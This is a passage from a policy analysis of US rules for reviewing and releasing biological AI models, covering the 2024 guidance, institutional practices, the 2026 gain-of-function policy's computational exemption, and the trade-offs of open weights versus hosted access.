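### Why it was not a decision rule

The guidance came closest to passing the test of scope. Part J.2 gives the example of a tool designed to predict which genetic changes would make a pathogen with pandemic potential more virulent, more transmissible or better at evading immunity. This closely matches the model of viral spread from the previous section. General-purpose models such as Evo 2 are harder to place. Its developers did not design it for that task, but part J.2 also covers tools with comparable risks, and the government set no threshold for how accurate or useful a model must be before it "directly" enables a design. The phrase "novel biological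 agent or toxin" is even looser, since it could cover many ordinary protein-design tools.

The government asked for an assessment but didn't specify which tasks the model should attempt, which existing tools to compare it with, or how much help to an attacker would be too much. It also didn't ask for a reviewer who understood modelling. Part J.2 suggests consulting an institution's security and information-technology offices, but they would normally know how to protect a model from theft rather than what it could do. A committee of microbiologists and biosafety officers might accept a developer's assurance that it had removed a dangerous ability, without knowing to ask whether fine-tuning would restore it.

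The institution had the authority to decide on a release, but the government did not specify which person or committee should make the decision. No federal official had to approve a release or be told about it. Agencies planned annual reports only on Category 1 and 2 research, so the government would have had no regular way to learn how many institutions were reviewing models or what they had decided.

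The guidance's clearest failing is that it imposed no consequences. An institution could choose anything from full publication to none, whatever its assessment found, and faced no penalty for making no assessment. Under the rest of the policy, an institution that broke the rules could lose federal funding for the project and for its other life-science research. That penalty did not apply to in silico work, because the government exempted oversight that institutions extended voluntarily from the policy's requirements.

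Officials had some reason not to make the guidance binding. There was no agreed way to test these models, and a binding rule might have delayed much harmless work. Voluntary reviews could have provided the experience needed to write a better rule, but only if institutions had reported what they did, which they had no duty to do.

### How four organisations responded

Van Andel Institute, a biomedical research institute in Michigan, made the advice a rule for its own staff. Its *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025), effective 13 January 2025, bars researchers from most kinds of on-site work with listed pathogens and toxins but allows them to study these agents by computer. Computer studies need prior approval only if experts would reasonably anticipate one of the nine Category 1 outcomes.

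In that case, the researcher tells the institute's vice president for research protections which agent the project involves, which outcome it might produce and how it might do so. The vice president weighs the benefits against the likelihood and scale of misuse, consults the biosafety and export-control committees as needed, and tries to answer within 60 days. If the project can proceed, the researcher must agree in writing to a risk mitigation plan and report every year. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose the project or their job.

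Van Andel's policy names a decision-maker and sets a deadline, a reporting duty and a sanction, none of which the government had provided for in silico work. But it has no standard for approval and no tests for a model. No finding requires the vice president to refuse a project or limit a release.

The scope is also uncertain because the institute borrowed outcomes that describe physical changes. It presumably meant to include predicted changes, since the rule would otherwise never apply, but it did not state this in its policy. Its appendix of 95 agents also omits SARS-CoV-2, so a model of how that virus's variants spread might not need approval, even though it resembles the government's example.

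Three other organisations described their practices in April 2025 at a workshop run by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the workshop's proceedings, includes an account from EvolutionaryScale, a start-up that builds protein models. The company first tests a model on a defined set of risk-related tasks. Outside experts then judge whether the model makes harm more likely or misuse easier, and whether the benefits of release outweigh the risks. The company can respond by filtering sequences, offering only hosted access, restricting the model to vetted partners or releasing it in stages.

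EvolutionaryScale left millions of viral sequences out of ESM3's training data and accepted that the model would be less useful to vaccine developers. Its process comes closer than Van Andel's to specifying the evidence a reviewer needs, but the company still makes the final decision about its own product.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government research centre, was extending its DURC and PEPP reviews to computational work. Its speaker at the National Academies workshop, Jim Brase, said the lab lacked the tools and policies to make release decisions consistently. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropy that funds and builds biological models, had struggled to find guidance and decided to write its own framework. Four organisations are too few to show how widely institutions followed the government's advice, and three of them had chosen to speak at a workshop on the subject.

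### What the workshop proposed

The National Science Foundation sponsored the workshop, which about 250 people attended. The proceedings record individual opinions, not a consensus. Participants suggested seven groups of criteria for assessing benefits and risks:

- benefits to society, such as better vaccines or help for underserved populations
- how accurate the model's predictions are, and how widely they apply
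- what the model can help design, especially more virulent or transmissible pathogens
- how easily someone can use the model and turn its output into something physical
- who oversees the model, who has access, and whether anyone can trace its data and use
- how well the model would suit an attacker, including one with little money
- whether the benefits or risks fall mainly on particular groups of people

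These criteria fit models better than questions written for laboratories, but participants gave them no weights or thresholds. One participant did say that a 50% chance of something highly concerning in a pool of designs was enough to justify precautions. If the participant meant this as a minimum, that threshold would exempt many projects that would have met the 2024 policy's standard of "non-trivial likelihood".

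Most participants also worried that harmless pieces of work could add up to a dangerous capability. If one study explains how to get from A to B and another how to get from B to C, a reviewer of the second needs to ask whether getting from A to C is dangerous. A committee that looks only at its own institution's model will probably not consider that question.

The options for sharing ranged from publishing the code and weights to offering hosted access. Some participants in the National Academies workshop suggested starting with limited access and widening it as developers assessed the risks. Lynda Stuart, a co-chair of the Academies' separate study of AI in the life sciences, raised the option of releasing a model while withholding certain data, but said this would make the model less useful for developing countermeasures and might not stop a determined attacker, who could retrain it on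 other data.

Participants disagreed about whether openness should be the default. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted open science unless there was a very specific need for control. Michael Imperiale, who had sat on NSABB during the H5N1 dispute, questioned that default because potentially dangerous work had become cheaper and accessible to many more people. The default matters most when evidence is missing, because it determines whether a developer can publish an untested model or has to test it first.

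They also disagreed about releasing work in stages. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press favoured revealing information gradually. Brase replied that some products, such as a biological design system, are hard to divide because a person either has access or doesn't, and that control is lost once anybody has access. He is right about models that people download, but not about models they use through a hosted service.

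Views also differed on who should decide. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a data repository, did not think researchers should be responsible for running a tiered system. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative thought researchers understood the risks of their own models better than funders could. Imperiale accepted that researchers were the experts but said they often overlooked the risks. He had not known about the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, until he joined NSABB.

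Expert reviewers can also disagree. When James Diggans of the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience and his team sought advice on publishing a study of weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders, opinions ranged widely. He warned that the most cautious reviewers can end up with the most influence, because authors keep removing information until everyone is satisfied. EvolutionaryScale's reviewers agreed fairly easily after the company asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks. The clear instruction probably helped, but it set aside long-term risks, which matter a great deal because released weights cannot be recalled.

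### Tying review to what models can do

Shortly before the workshop, an Academies committee had published its own assessment of what biological models could do. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) separates three harmful uses:

- Designing toxins and other simple molecules: existing tools could do this, but the committee expected any harm to be local.
- Making an existing pathogen more virulent: tools might predict some very specific features related to virulence, but suitable data were scarce and the biology was complex.
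- Designing a virus from scratch: no available tool could do this, and the committee knew of no data set for training one.

In all three cases, someone would still have to make and test the design in a laboratory. The committee therefore advised against restrictions based on predictions of future abilities and recommended an "if-then" strategy. The Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute would watch for new data and abilities and set thresholds that trigger risk assessment and mitigation. For example, if researchers built large data sets linking viral sequences to how outbreaks spread, officials would check for new models that predict transmissibility. The committee regarded data as an early warning because developers need good data before they can train a capable model.

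*The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a commentary from the University of Virginia, praises this strategy for letting useful research continue while officials watch for measurable signs of danger. That is an advantage over a vague instruction to weigh risks and benefits. But the committee's examples all lead to more monitoring or assessment, and none restricts a release. A workshop participant suggested a version closer to a release rule, in which experts would review a model before publication if it can design a new pathogen with high fidelity.

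Discovering a dangerous ability late is a bigger problem for open weights, because officials cannot control the copies after publication. Monitoring the data could alert them earlier, but it would not replace testing the finished model before release.

The committee's third finding is now outdated, at least for viruses that infect bacteria, because the phage experiment at Arc and Stanford produced working viruses from genome models' designs. One could argue that the finding still holds because these designs drew on a known family and were not truly from scratch. The experiment also did not show whether a model could do the same for a virus that infects people.

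The experiment did, however, test one of the committee's own conditions, which was that officials should assess the risk of bioweapons if a model could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus". Its success rate of about 6% might count as predictable to someone who can test hundreds of designs, but not to someone who can test only ten. An if-then rule needs a number, such as one working virus per hundred designs. Without one, officials can accept the same results and still disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed.

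The government has since put more effort into controlling the step from design to physical DNA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, the White House released a national screening policy on 5 November 2026. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers that check customers and orders. The Academies committee had also considered screening an important checkpoint that needed more research. The policy's duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of biological models, who still have to decide for themselves what to release.

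## The 2026 policy and its exemption for computational research

In July 2026 the government replaced the 2024 policy, including its voluntary guidance on models, with a ban on federal funding for some laboratory research. The new policy exempts nearly all research done only on computers, so it gives developers little help in deciding whether to release a model. But it corrects several faults in earlier reviews of pathogen research, and some of those corrections would suit models.

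### Executive Order 14292

The policy carries out Executive Order 14292 of May 2025, in which President Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy and a pause in dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. He also told agencies to revise or replace the federal rules for screening synthetic DNA orders, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The order also calls for a separate strategy on research without federal funding, according to CITI Program, which provides compliance training for researchers.

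Reason (2025) explained that independent oversight outside the department that funds the research would need an act of Congress, not just an order. According to GAO, members of the Senate and the House introduced bills in March 2025 to create an independent board. Like its predecessors, the 2026 policy works through grant terms. The U.S. Government concedes in a footnote that stopping all DGOF research in the country would take new legislation.

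### What the policy bans

The policy bars federal funding for DGOF research and for life-science research involving foreign "entities of concern". A project is DGOF research if it meets three conditions:

- It uses a biological agent.
- It seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes.
- It could result in "significant negative societal consequences".

The seven outcomes are almost unchanged from the 2012 DURC policy and include making an agent more harmful, helping it spread and changing the hosts it can infect. The new policy drops the 2012 exception for work that disrupts immunity for a clinical or agricultural reason. Making an agent more harmful now includes creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's ordinary molecules.

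Officials also dropped the lists of agents, which is the bigger change. The DURC policies did not cover Boston University's hybrid of two SARS-CoV-2 strains, because the virus was not on their list. A researcher seeking federal money for similar work today would have to assess it against the seven outcomes.

The policy has no list of agents, so it starts from a huge range of organisms. It defines a biological agent to include any microorganism that can harm a person, an animal, a plant "or other living organism". A bacteriophage qualifies because it kills bacteria, and a laboratory that changes which bacteria a phage can infect has altered its host range. Few people would want to ban such work, but it falls outside the policy only because it is very unlikely to have significant negative societal consequences. That criterion will probably decide many cases.

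The government defines these consequences as substantial harm to a critical area such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. One example is an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system no longer works properly. Smaller effects on several areas can also add up to a significant consequence. The definition sets no threshold in deaths or dollars.

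The policy's standard still requires the judgement that P3CO panels found hardest, weighing benefits against risks, although the U.S. Government calls it "a single, clear standard" that replaces "complex and subjective policies". The policy's opening section states that the benefits of some research clearly do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research under any circumstances. But a footnote to the definition of DGOF research calls for weighing possible contributions to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm. A committee could therefore decide that an experiment is not DGOF research because its medical benefits are large. Officials have in effect moved P3CO's benefit-risk criterion into the definition of banned research, again without a scale or threshold.

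### Review by a single body

Research that "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes, with similar consequences, counts as potential DGOF research, which agencies may fund after a review. Whether work is banned or reviewable depends on how likely the outcome is. "Potential" means a non-trivial likelihood, much as "reasonably anticipated" did in 2024, but the policy does not define "substantial risk", the threshold for banned work, so reviewers could disagree about which projects are banned.

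The researcher and the institutional review entity prepare an initial risk-benefit analysis before applying for funding. If the agency is interested, they add a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan, which must now show how the project will avoid DGOF research. A single independent third-party body reviews these documents for the whole government and aims to make a recommendation within 90 days, or 30 days for urgent cases.

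P3CO's panel could accept work with an enhanced pathogen if the work met eight criteria. The new body has to ensure that a project is not DGOF research, so a researcher must redesign or drop the dangerous part.

The body is less independent than its name suggests, because funding agencies set it up, officials sit on it, and it only advises the agency. It would still be more open than P3CO's panel, because it must provide its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report publicly every year. The policy's list of the expertise the body needs includes cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement but not AI or computational biology, although the body can add other fields.

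### Attestations, audits and penalties

Under P3CO, outsiders could not see which projects an agency had chosen not to refer. The 2026 policy tries to fix this by requiring each lead researcher to attest in writing whether a proposal is DGOF or potential DGOF research, and requiring the institution to certify the answer. Each year, the review body may audit up to 25% of the negative attestations, chosen at random.

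If the body audited the maximum 25% of attestations, a researcher who filed one false attestation a year for four years would have about a 68% chance of facing at least one audit. But there is no minimum, so the body could audit none. It is also somewhat unclear whether agencies must send the body attestations for every proposal or only for those already flagged. Audits would be much less useful in the second case, because any missed project would be among the unflagged proposals.

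A researcher who unexpectedly produces DGOF results must stop and report them within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*, a legal analysis, warns that a false certification could also expose institutions to claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises those who obtain federal money by deception.

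Attestation and audit would suit biological models fairly well. A funder could require developers to sign a statement of what their tests found, then rerun the tests on a random sample of models. An auditor with a copy of the model can check the developer's results directly, whereas an auditor of pathogen research can only judge whether a forecast was reasonable. The threat of losing federal money would still have little effect on companies that receive none.

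### What the computational clause allows

"Purely computational" research, including building models and using them to design new forms of biological agents, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity ...". The policy still applies to any proposal to create or modify an agent that would meet the definition of DGOF or potential DGOF research, even if the design came from a computer.

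The ban therefore does not cover any of the three university models discussed under the 2024 categories, including the one that predicts how changes in a respiratory virus affect its spread. The laboratory may also use that model to design a virus and publish the design. The policy begins to apply when someone seeks federal funding to make the virus.

The exemption covers only "purely" computational research, so the ban could still apply when a laboratory makes altered viruses to collect training data. This may slow the development of some worrying models, since suitable data are scarce, but it does not affect data that already exist.

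Research that the policy does not prohibit may still require some paperwork. Institutions with federal life-science funding must evaluate all their life-science research against the policy's definitions, and its definition of life sciences includes bioinformatics. A federally funded modeller would probably sign a negative attestation, which would be true because training a model is not research with a biological agent. An auditor would have no reason to ask what the model can do. The 2024 guidance encouraged institutions to assess models that could directly enable the design of a dangerous pathogen, but the 2026 policy does not.

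NIH (2026) drew a similar line that August in a separate draft policy on biosafety, which applies to research with biohazards "in laboratory settings".

The exemption's one merit as a rule is that a developer can easily tell whether it applies. But it treats a model of wheat proteins and a model of viral spread the same way, so it cannot help anyone choose between hosted access and open weights.

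### Whether a download involves an entity of concern

If a developer publishes a model's weights, a download in a country of concern would almost certainly not end the exemption. The policy defines research as involving an entity of concern if it takes place in a country of concern, or if a listed institution or individual conducts it outside the United States.

Suppose a university in Ohio trains a model with federal money and uploads the weights, and a laboratory in a listed country downloads them the next day. The university did its research in Ohio with its own staff. The foreign laboratory is doing research in a country of concern, but the policy doesn't control that work because the US government doesn't fund it. The same is true if the laboratory queries a hosted version of the model.

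If the foreign laboratory had instead helped to train the model under the university's grant, the government could not have funded the project, even if the model was harmless. The policy treats anyone who contributes to a project in a "substantive, measurable way" as key personnel, paid or not, so the next version of a published model might lose the exemption if the university adopts changes from a volunteer programmer at a listed institution abroad. The policy does not address this case, so agencies would have to settle it in their guidance.

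The definition controls who takes part in federally funded research but not who receives the results, which has an odd effect on release. A joint project with a listed university on wheat proteins would lose its federal funding, while an American laboratory could post a model of viral spread for that same university to download. Export-control law might restrict who receives the results, and the policy leaves that law unchanged.

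### Information as a harm

The exemption is hard to reconcile with the policy's definition of harm. Significant negative societal consequences can include an "information hazard", which is harm that comes from spreading knowledge, so dangerous knowledge can help bring a project under the ban. But the ban covers only research with a biological agent, so it treats the same knowledge differently depending on how someone obtained it. A laboratory that altered viruses to learn which changes help them spread among people would probably be ineligible for federal money, while one that trained a model to predict those changes would be eligible and could publish its predictions.

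One defense of the difference is that an experiment confirms a result, whereas a prediction may be wrong. Someone with a list of unconfirmed changes would still have to test them, and most might fail, as most of the phage designs from Arc and Stanford did. This is a good reason to be lenient with weak models, but it becomes less convincing as predictions improve, and the exemption applies however accurate they are.

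Another passage in the policy might apply to some models. It requires research institutions to "avoid public release of information compromising national security" and does not limit this duty to laboratory results, so a cautious university lawyer could read it as covering model weights. But the policy gives no test for what compromises national security, and the government has said that it does not intend to impede the publication of basic or applied research. A university that withheld a model on this basis would be guessing at what the government wanted.

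### Arguments over the line

The policy gives no reason for exempting computational work, but there is a reasonable case for it. A design cannot infect anyone until somebody makes the agent, which takes materials, equipment and skill. Governments have practical ways to control some of these. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers and scientists in a letter calling for a law requiring screening of synthetic DNA orders. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), published by FAI, the think tank that helped to organise the letter, describes it.

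Models are also useful to many people who will never work with a dangerous pathogen. RAND's Steph Guerra hopes they will speed up the search for treatments for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. The DGOF ban would suit such research poorly, because it offers no way to approve a banned project with conditions. If officials had extended it to software, a university might have abandoned a useful vaccine model only because nobody could show that the model carried no substantial risk. The exemption also fits the administration's wider plans. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, biotechnology is a priority of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up research with AI.

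The main argument against the exemption is that whoever makes the agent may have no federal grant, an argument that also applied to the 2024 policy. The new policy only encourages institutions without federal funds to adopt similar oversight, and warns that not doing so may affect their chances of getting federal money later.

DNA screening leaves a similar gap. The 2024 framework, as ASPR describes it, applied as a condition of federal life-science funding, and the national screening policy of November 2026 has the same limit. NIH has given its grantees until 13 July 2027 to comply for synthetic DNA and until 11 October 2027 for the machines that make it. The earlier rules stay in force until then. The signatories of the June letter asked for a law because screening does not already cover everyone.

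Even then, screening would not stop every attacker. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises a RAND report which concludes that controls on materials or information might defeat individuals with few resources, but that states and other well-resourced groups could get round them. Supporters of the exemption can reply that restricting models would not stop a state either, since it could train its own. That reply does not cover the groups in between, which might find a supplier that does not check orders.

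The gap is a good reason to review some models before release, but not to extend the ban to them. The policy already lets agencies fund one category of research after review. Officials could have required tests and a review for federally funded models with abilities close to the seven outcomes, while exempting all other computational work.

The policy directs OSTP to convene an interagency group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The group has no deadline for its first meeting, no duty to publish anything and no power over a grant or a release. Nextgov therefore overstates its role in describing it as an oversight body that will review the use of the technology. The group's findings could still feed into OSTP's review of the policy, which is due at least every four years. That is a long time in this field, since Arc released Evo 2 less than 18 months before the policy appeared.

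### Implementation by December 2026

The government set most of its deadlines in days from 20 July.

| Due | Task | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 | Agencies set up the review body | No apparent public announcement |
| 17 November 2026 | Agencies issue guidance | No NIH guidance listed by Harvard Medical School on 24 November |
| 16 January 2027 | Institutions set up review entities and appoint a contact for DGOF research | Not yet due |
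| No date | OSTP convenes the AI-biology group | No apparent public announcement |

The evidence on guidance comes from Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a tracker of rule changes. A week after the November deadline, it still listed the policy among future changes to watch and advised institutions to keep monitoring agencies. It also listed NIH's guidance on DNA screening, which NIH published on 13 November, eight days after the White House released the screening policy.

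Agencies may argue that they are not late, because the policy's opening section gives them 180 days to issue guidance, which would move the deadline to 16 January. The implementation section gives them 120 days, and NIH's notice uses that shorter period.

The delay matters to laboratories whose work NIH paused in 2025, because NIH will lift the suspension only when agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists. Until then, even projects that the new body would approve have to wait. By late November some projects had been on hold for about 17 months. Modellers face no such wait, so some virologists may turn to computational work, which would increase the number of models that nobody has to review.

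### Reactions from scientists and universities

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, welcomed the policy as the first explicit prohibition of DGOF research. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes about risky research for the group Biosafety Now, also welcomed it. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he concludes that it bans experiments like the H5N1 studies by Fouchier and Kawaoka. He likes the separate treatment of uncertain cases, since no list could cover everything researchers might do. He notes without objection that purely computational work remains acceptable.

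ASM, the American microbiologists' society, objected to the breadth of the ban. It warned that shutting down these categories of research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar fears about preparedness among other infectious disease and biosafety experts. Their dispute with the government is about laboratory research and repeats the disagreement over benefits that GAO found among its eight experts.

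Universities have mostly responded by preparing to comply. UCLA (2026) told its researchers about the policy within days of its release. In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, Cobb (2026) described the new committees and attestations to members of the biologists' federation FASEB and encouraged institutions to read the full text. The legal analysis on Mondaq advised universities to start before agencies issued guidance, because universities would have to evaluate all their life-science research, train researchers every year and monitor some work that the government does not fund. A university that also wants to review its biological models will need to find staff for that too, and the policy does not penalize universities that skip this review.

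## Physical containment compared with copyable weights

Under the 2026 policy, a scientist who unexpectedly produces a dangerous pathogen must stop work immediately and report it. Stopping helps because the pathogen is in a known building, a limited group of people can reach it, and the laboratory can destroy it. A developer who discovers a danger in published weights can also stop work, but other people already have the file. Several duties in the pathogen rules depend on physical control of the pathogen. The table compares a pathogen with model weights and gives the duty most closely connected to each property.

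| Property | Pathogen in a high-containment laboratory | Published weights | Related duty, and its counterpart for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a copy | Low for a laboratory that already has a sample; high for anyone else | Almost nothing | Accounting for agents: no counterpart after publication |
| Number of holders | Limited and recorded | Unlimited and unknown | Keeping a list of staff: a host can register its users |
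| Skill and equipment | Trained staff and a specialised building | Some programming and a suitable processor | Training staff: a host can require it |
| Inspection | Officials can visit the site | Anyone can test the file, but nobody can visit every user | Site inspections: partial counterpart |
| Halting | The laboratory stops the work | The developer stops only its own work | Halting research: possible during training and hosting |
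| Destruction | The laboratory destroys its samples | The developer deletes only its own copies | Destroying agents: no counterpart after publication |
| Accidental escape | Can infect people | Infects no one | Limits on physical access: cybersecurity, until publication |
| Steps from possession to harm | Possibly a single accident | Design, materials, laboratory work and release | Review of experiments: still covers funded laboratories that build a design |

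### Duties that depend on knowing who has a copy

The Federal Select Agent Program controls physical access to listed pathogens and toxins by licensing their possession. At the end of 2024 it had 230 registered organisations, of which 181 could work at biosafety level 3 and eight at level 4, the highest. The programme had approved 8,902 people to handle the agents, after an FBI check of each person's records. Organisations also need permission for every transfer, and they completed 188 in 2024. By comparison, people downloaded Evo 2 more than 100,000 times in about its first 13 months.

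This control applies to the material itself, regardless of who funds the research. About 17% of the registered organisations are commercial companies, which the grant-based policies often did not cover.

The U.S. Government used the same kind of control in its 2024 research policy, telling institutions to account for the agents and toxins produced by reviewed work and to destroy them once they were no longer needed. An organisation that leaves the select agent programme, as three did in 2024, must document that it has destroyed everything it held or transferred it to another registered organisation. A developer can delete its own copy of a model, but once others have downloaded the weights, it cannot prove that every copy has been destroyed.

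Physical accounting has gaps too. In 2024, laboratories reported no thefts but nine losses, meaning agents they could not account for. Many listed agents also exist outside laboratories, including bacteria that infect cattle, so no register covers every copy. The programme received 1,484 notifications that year from laboratories that had identified a listed agent or toxin, for example while testing a patient's sample. An enhanced pathogen at first exists only where someone made it, so physical control was strongest for the pathogens that P3CO covered. A model release rule therefore loses more physical control if it borrows from P3CO than if it borrows from the wider DURC policies.

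Inspection carries over to models in part. The 2024 policy told agencies to phase in site visits, or to review evidence of visits by others, as far as their budgets allowed. The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024, and in 2025 it issued 164 final inspection reports, which took 19 business days on average. Inspecting a model can be faster, because an exact copy behaves the same way anywhere and outside researchers can test open weights without asking permission. But a laboratory inspector also sees how people store and handle the pathogen, while testing published weights shows only what the model can do, not what its users are doing. A host that runs the model for users could show an inspector its records of who used it and what they asked.

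Training has the same limitation. Under the 2024 policy, lead researchers had to ensure that the people they supervised were trained and had demonstrated competence. The 2026 policy extends training and oversight to collaborating partners. Both versions work only if the lead researcher can identify everyone involved. A developer that hosts its model could refuse access to anyone who had not completed a course. If it released the weights under an open licence, it could set the same condition but would have no way to find out who had ignored it.

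### Weights infect no one

In other respects the pathogen is more dangerous than the weights. Laboratories reported 273 releases of select agents in 2024, or about five a week. The select agent programme counts any worker exposure, as well as any escape past the primary containment barriers, as a release. None of these releases made anybody ill or spread outside the laboratory, and the programme has recorded no deaths among laboratory workers since it began in 2003. That is a good record, but minor accidents are still routine in the country's most closely supervised laboratories. A single accident with a pathogen that spreads easily and causes severe disease could start an outbreak.

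Model weights cannot infect the people who handle them. If a hosted model's weights leak, more people have them, but nobody is harmed until one of those people decides to misuse them and succeeds. A release rule therefore does not need a counterpart to the duties that protect workers from infection.

Someone who wants to cause harm with a model must also turn its output into something physical, which takes materials and laboratory skill. The best evidence on how much skill is needed comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading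 language models of the time, with some of the usual safety filters switched off.

Only four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them. However, Hong and colleagues found that people with the models tended to get further through the intermediate steps. When they later analyzed all the tasks together, they estimated that people with a model were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a modest hindrance to a substantial benefit.

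The trial probably understates one part of the barrier, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials. It also tested chatbots, which can explain a procedure, and a biological model would help a beginner at the bench even less. But the trial did not include trained biologists, who already have much of the skill these participants lacked and might need only a good design.

AI seems to help much more with work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of 57 beginners in biology, 47 of whom had a scientific or technical background and could program. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that participants with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. According to the same review, no known published study has confirmed in the laboratory that a new human pathogen designed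 by AI works.

The review cites an analysis which argues that people overstate how strong a barrier laboratory skill is, and that newer language models can accurately guide a user through difficult laboratory work. It also describes an AI-directed robot that grew cells about as well as people do by hand. This evidence doesn't show that the barrier has gone, but the barrier could weaken over the next few years, when weights published today will still be available. A developer who publishes a model because laboratory work is hard is assuming that it will stay hard for as long as the model is useful.

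### What it costs to be unable to withdraw a model

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the ability to withdraw a model can matter. A developer compares open release with hosted access over two years. Open release yields a benefit of 10 a year, while hosted access yields 7 because some research needs the weights themselves. With probability *p*, somebody discovers after the first year that the model is dangerous. If the weights are public, the resulting harm is 200. If the model is hosted, the developer withdraws it and the harm is only 20, but users lose the second year's benefit of 7.

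The average value of each option is then:

- open release: 20 − 200*p*
- hosted access: 14 − 27*p*, where 27 is the harm of 20 plus the lost benefit of 7

Releasing the weights and hosting the model have equal expected value when 173*p* = 6, or *p* is about 3.5%, where *p* is the probability that the model is unsafe. Hosting is better when *p* is higher. A developer who was 95% sure that the model was safe should still host it, because hosting gives up a benefit of 6 to avoid a 5% chance of losing 173.

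The answer depends on the assumptions, so the next table changes them one at a time.

| Change | Open release | Alternative | Alternative is better when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 − 200*p* | 14 − 27*p* | 3.5% |
| Hosted access yields 9 a year | 20 − 200*p* | 18 − 29*p* | 1.2% |
| Open release causes harm of only 50 | 20 − 50*p* | 14 − 27*p* | 26% |
| The host reacts slowly, and the harm is 100 | 20 − 200*p* | 14 − 107*p* | 6.5% |
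| The host reacts too late, and the harm is 200 | 20 − 200*p* | 14 − 207*p* | Never |
| The developer hosts for a year, then publishes if nobody finds a danger | 20 − 200*p* | 17 − 30*p* | 1.8% |

Supporters of hosting should worry about hosts that are slow to detect danger. A host can't prevent a disaster by withdrawing a model if the disaster is the first sign of danger. A host that keeps no useful records and tests nothing after launch gives up some of the benefits of openness for little added safety.

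Hosting for a year before publishing does better than permanent hosting at every value of *p* below 100%, partly because the example assumes that a year is long enough to reveal any danger. Some dangers might appear only after someone retrains the model, which ordinary users of a hosted service may be unable to do. The developer would need to give a few trusted testers fuller access during that year, or the wait would reveal little about the risk of publishing. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a similar approach for advanced open-weight models generally, in which developers defer a release until it meets concrete, testable safety criteria.

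A committee would have to guess both *p* and the size of the harm for a real model. Reviewers can still use the calculation to find out why they disagree. Two reviewers who both put the danger at 5% can reach opposite conclusions because one thinks hosting would barely hinder researchers and the other thinks it would shut many of them out. They could settle part of that disagreement by asking researchers what they need.

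### When a rival publishes anyway

Developers often argue that withholding a model is pointless because somebody else will publish one like it. This is plausible for biological models, because many developers make them and they are often cheap to train. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The survey examined 57 leading tools in detail, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Language models raise a similar concern. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge.

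Suppose a rival publishes an equivalent model at the start of the first year, whatever the developer in the example does. Everyone can then download the rival's weights, so researchers get the benefits of openness, the world faces the full risk, and the developer's choice makes no difference. If the rival is only 50% likely to publish, the choice matters half the time, and in those cases the calculation is the same as before. The chance of a rival release therefore makes the decision less important, but it leaves the threshold at 3.5% and doesn't strengthen the case for open release.

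The argument is stronger if the rival's model would help attackers but not honest researchers, perhaps because it is so badly documented that only determined people would make the effort to use it. Publishing the developer's own model would then help honest researchers while adding little danger. In the example, a 50% chance of such a rival raises the threshold to about 7%, and a 90% chance raises it to about 35%.

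A developer who makes this argument needs to show that the rival's model is equivalent, that its release is likely, and that honest users would gain little from the rival's model. The last condition will often be hard to meet, because scientists can usually use any model that attackers can. The developer should also consider whether its own release would encourage the rival to release, which would be a reason to hold back.

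### Materials and information

The rules for pathogen research have always had to deal with things that people can copy, so copying is not the basic difference between that research and AI models. Once journals had printed the H5N1 and horsepox papers, nobody could recall them, just as nobody can recall released model weights. The 2024 policy's requirement to destroy agents covered the pathogen but not the results, so a laboratory could destroy every sample of a virus and still leave a published account that helped someone else make it.

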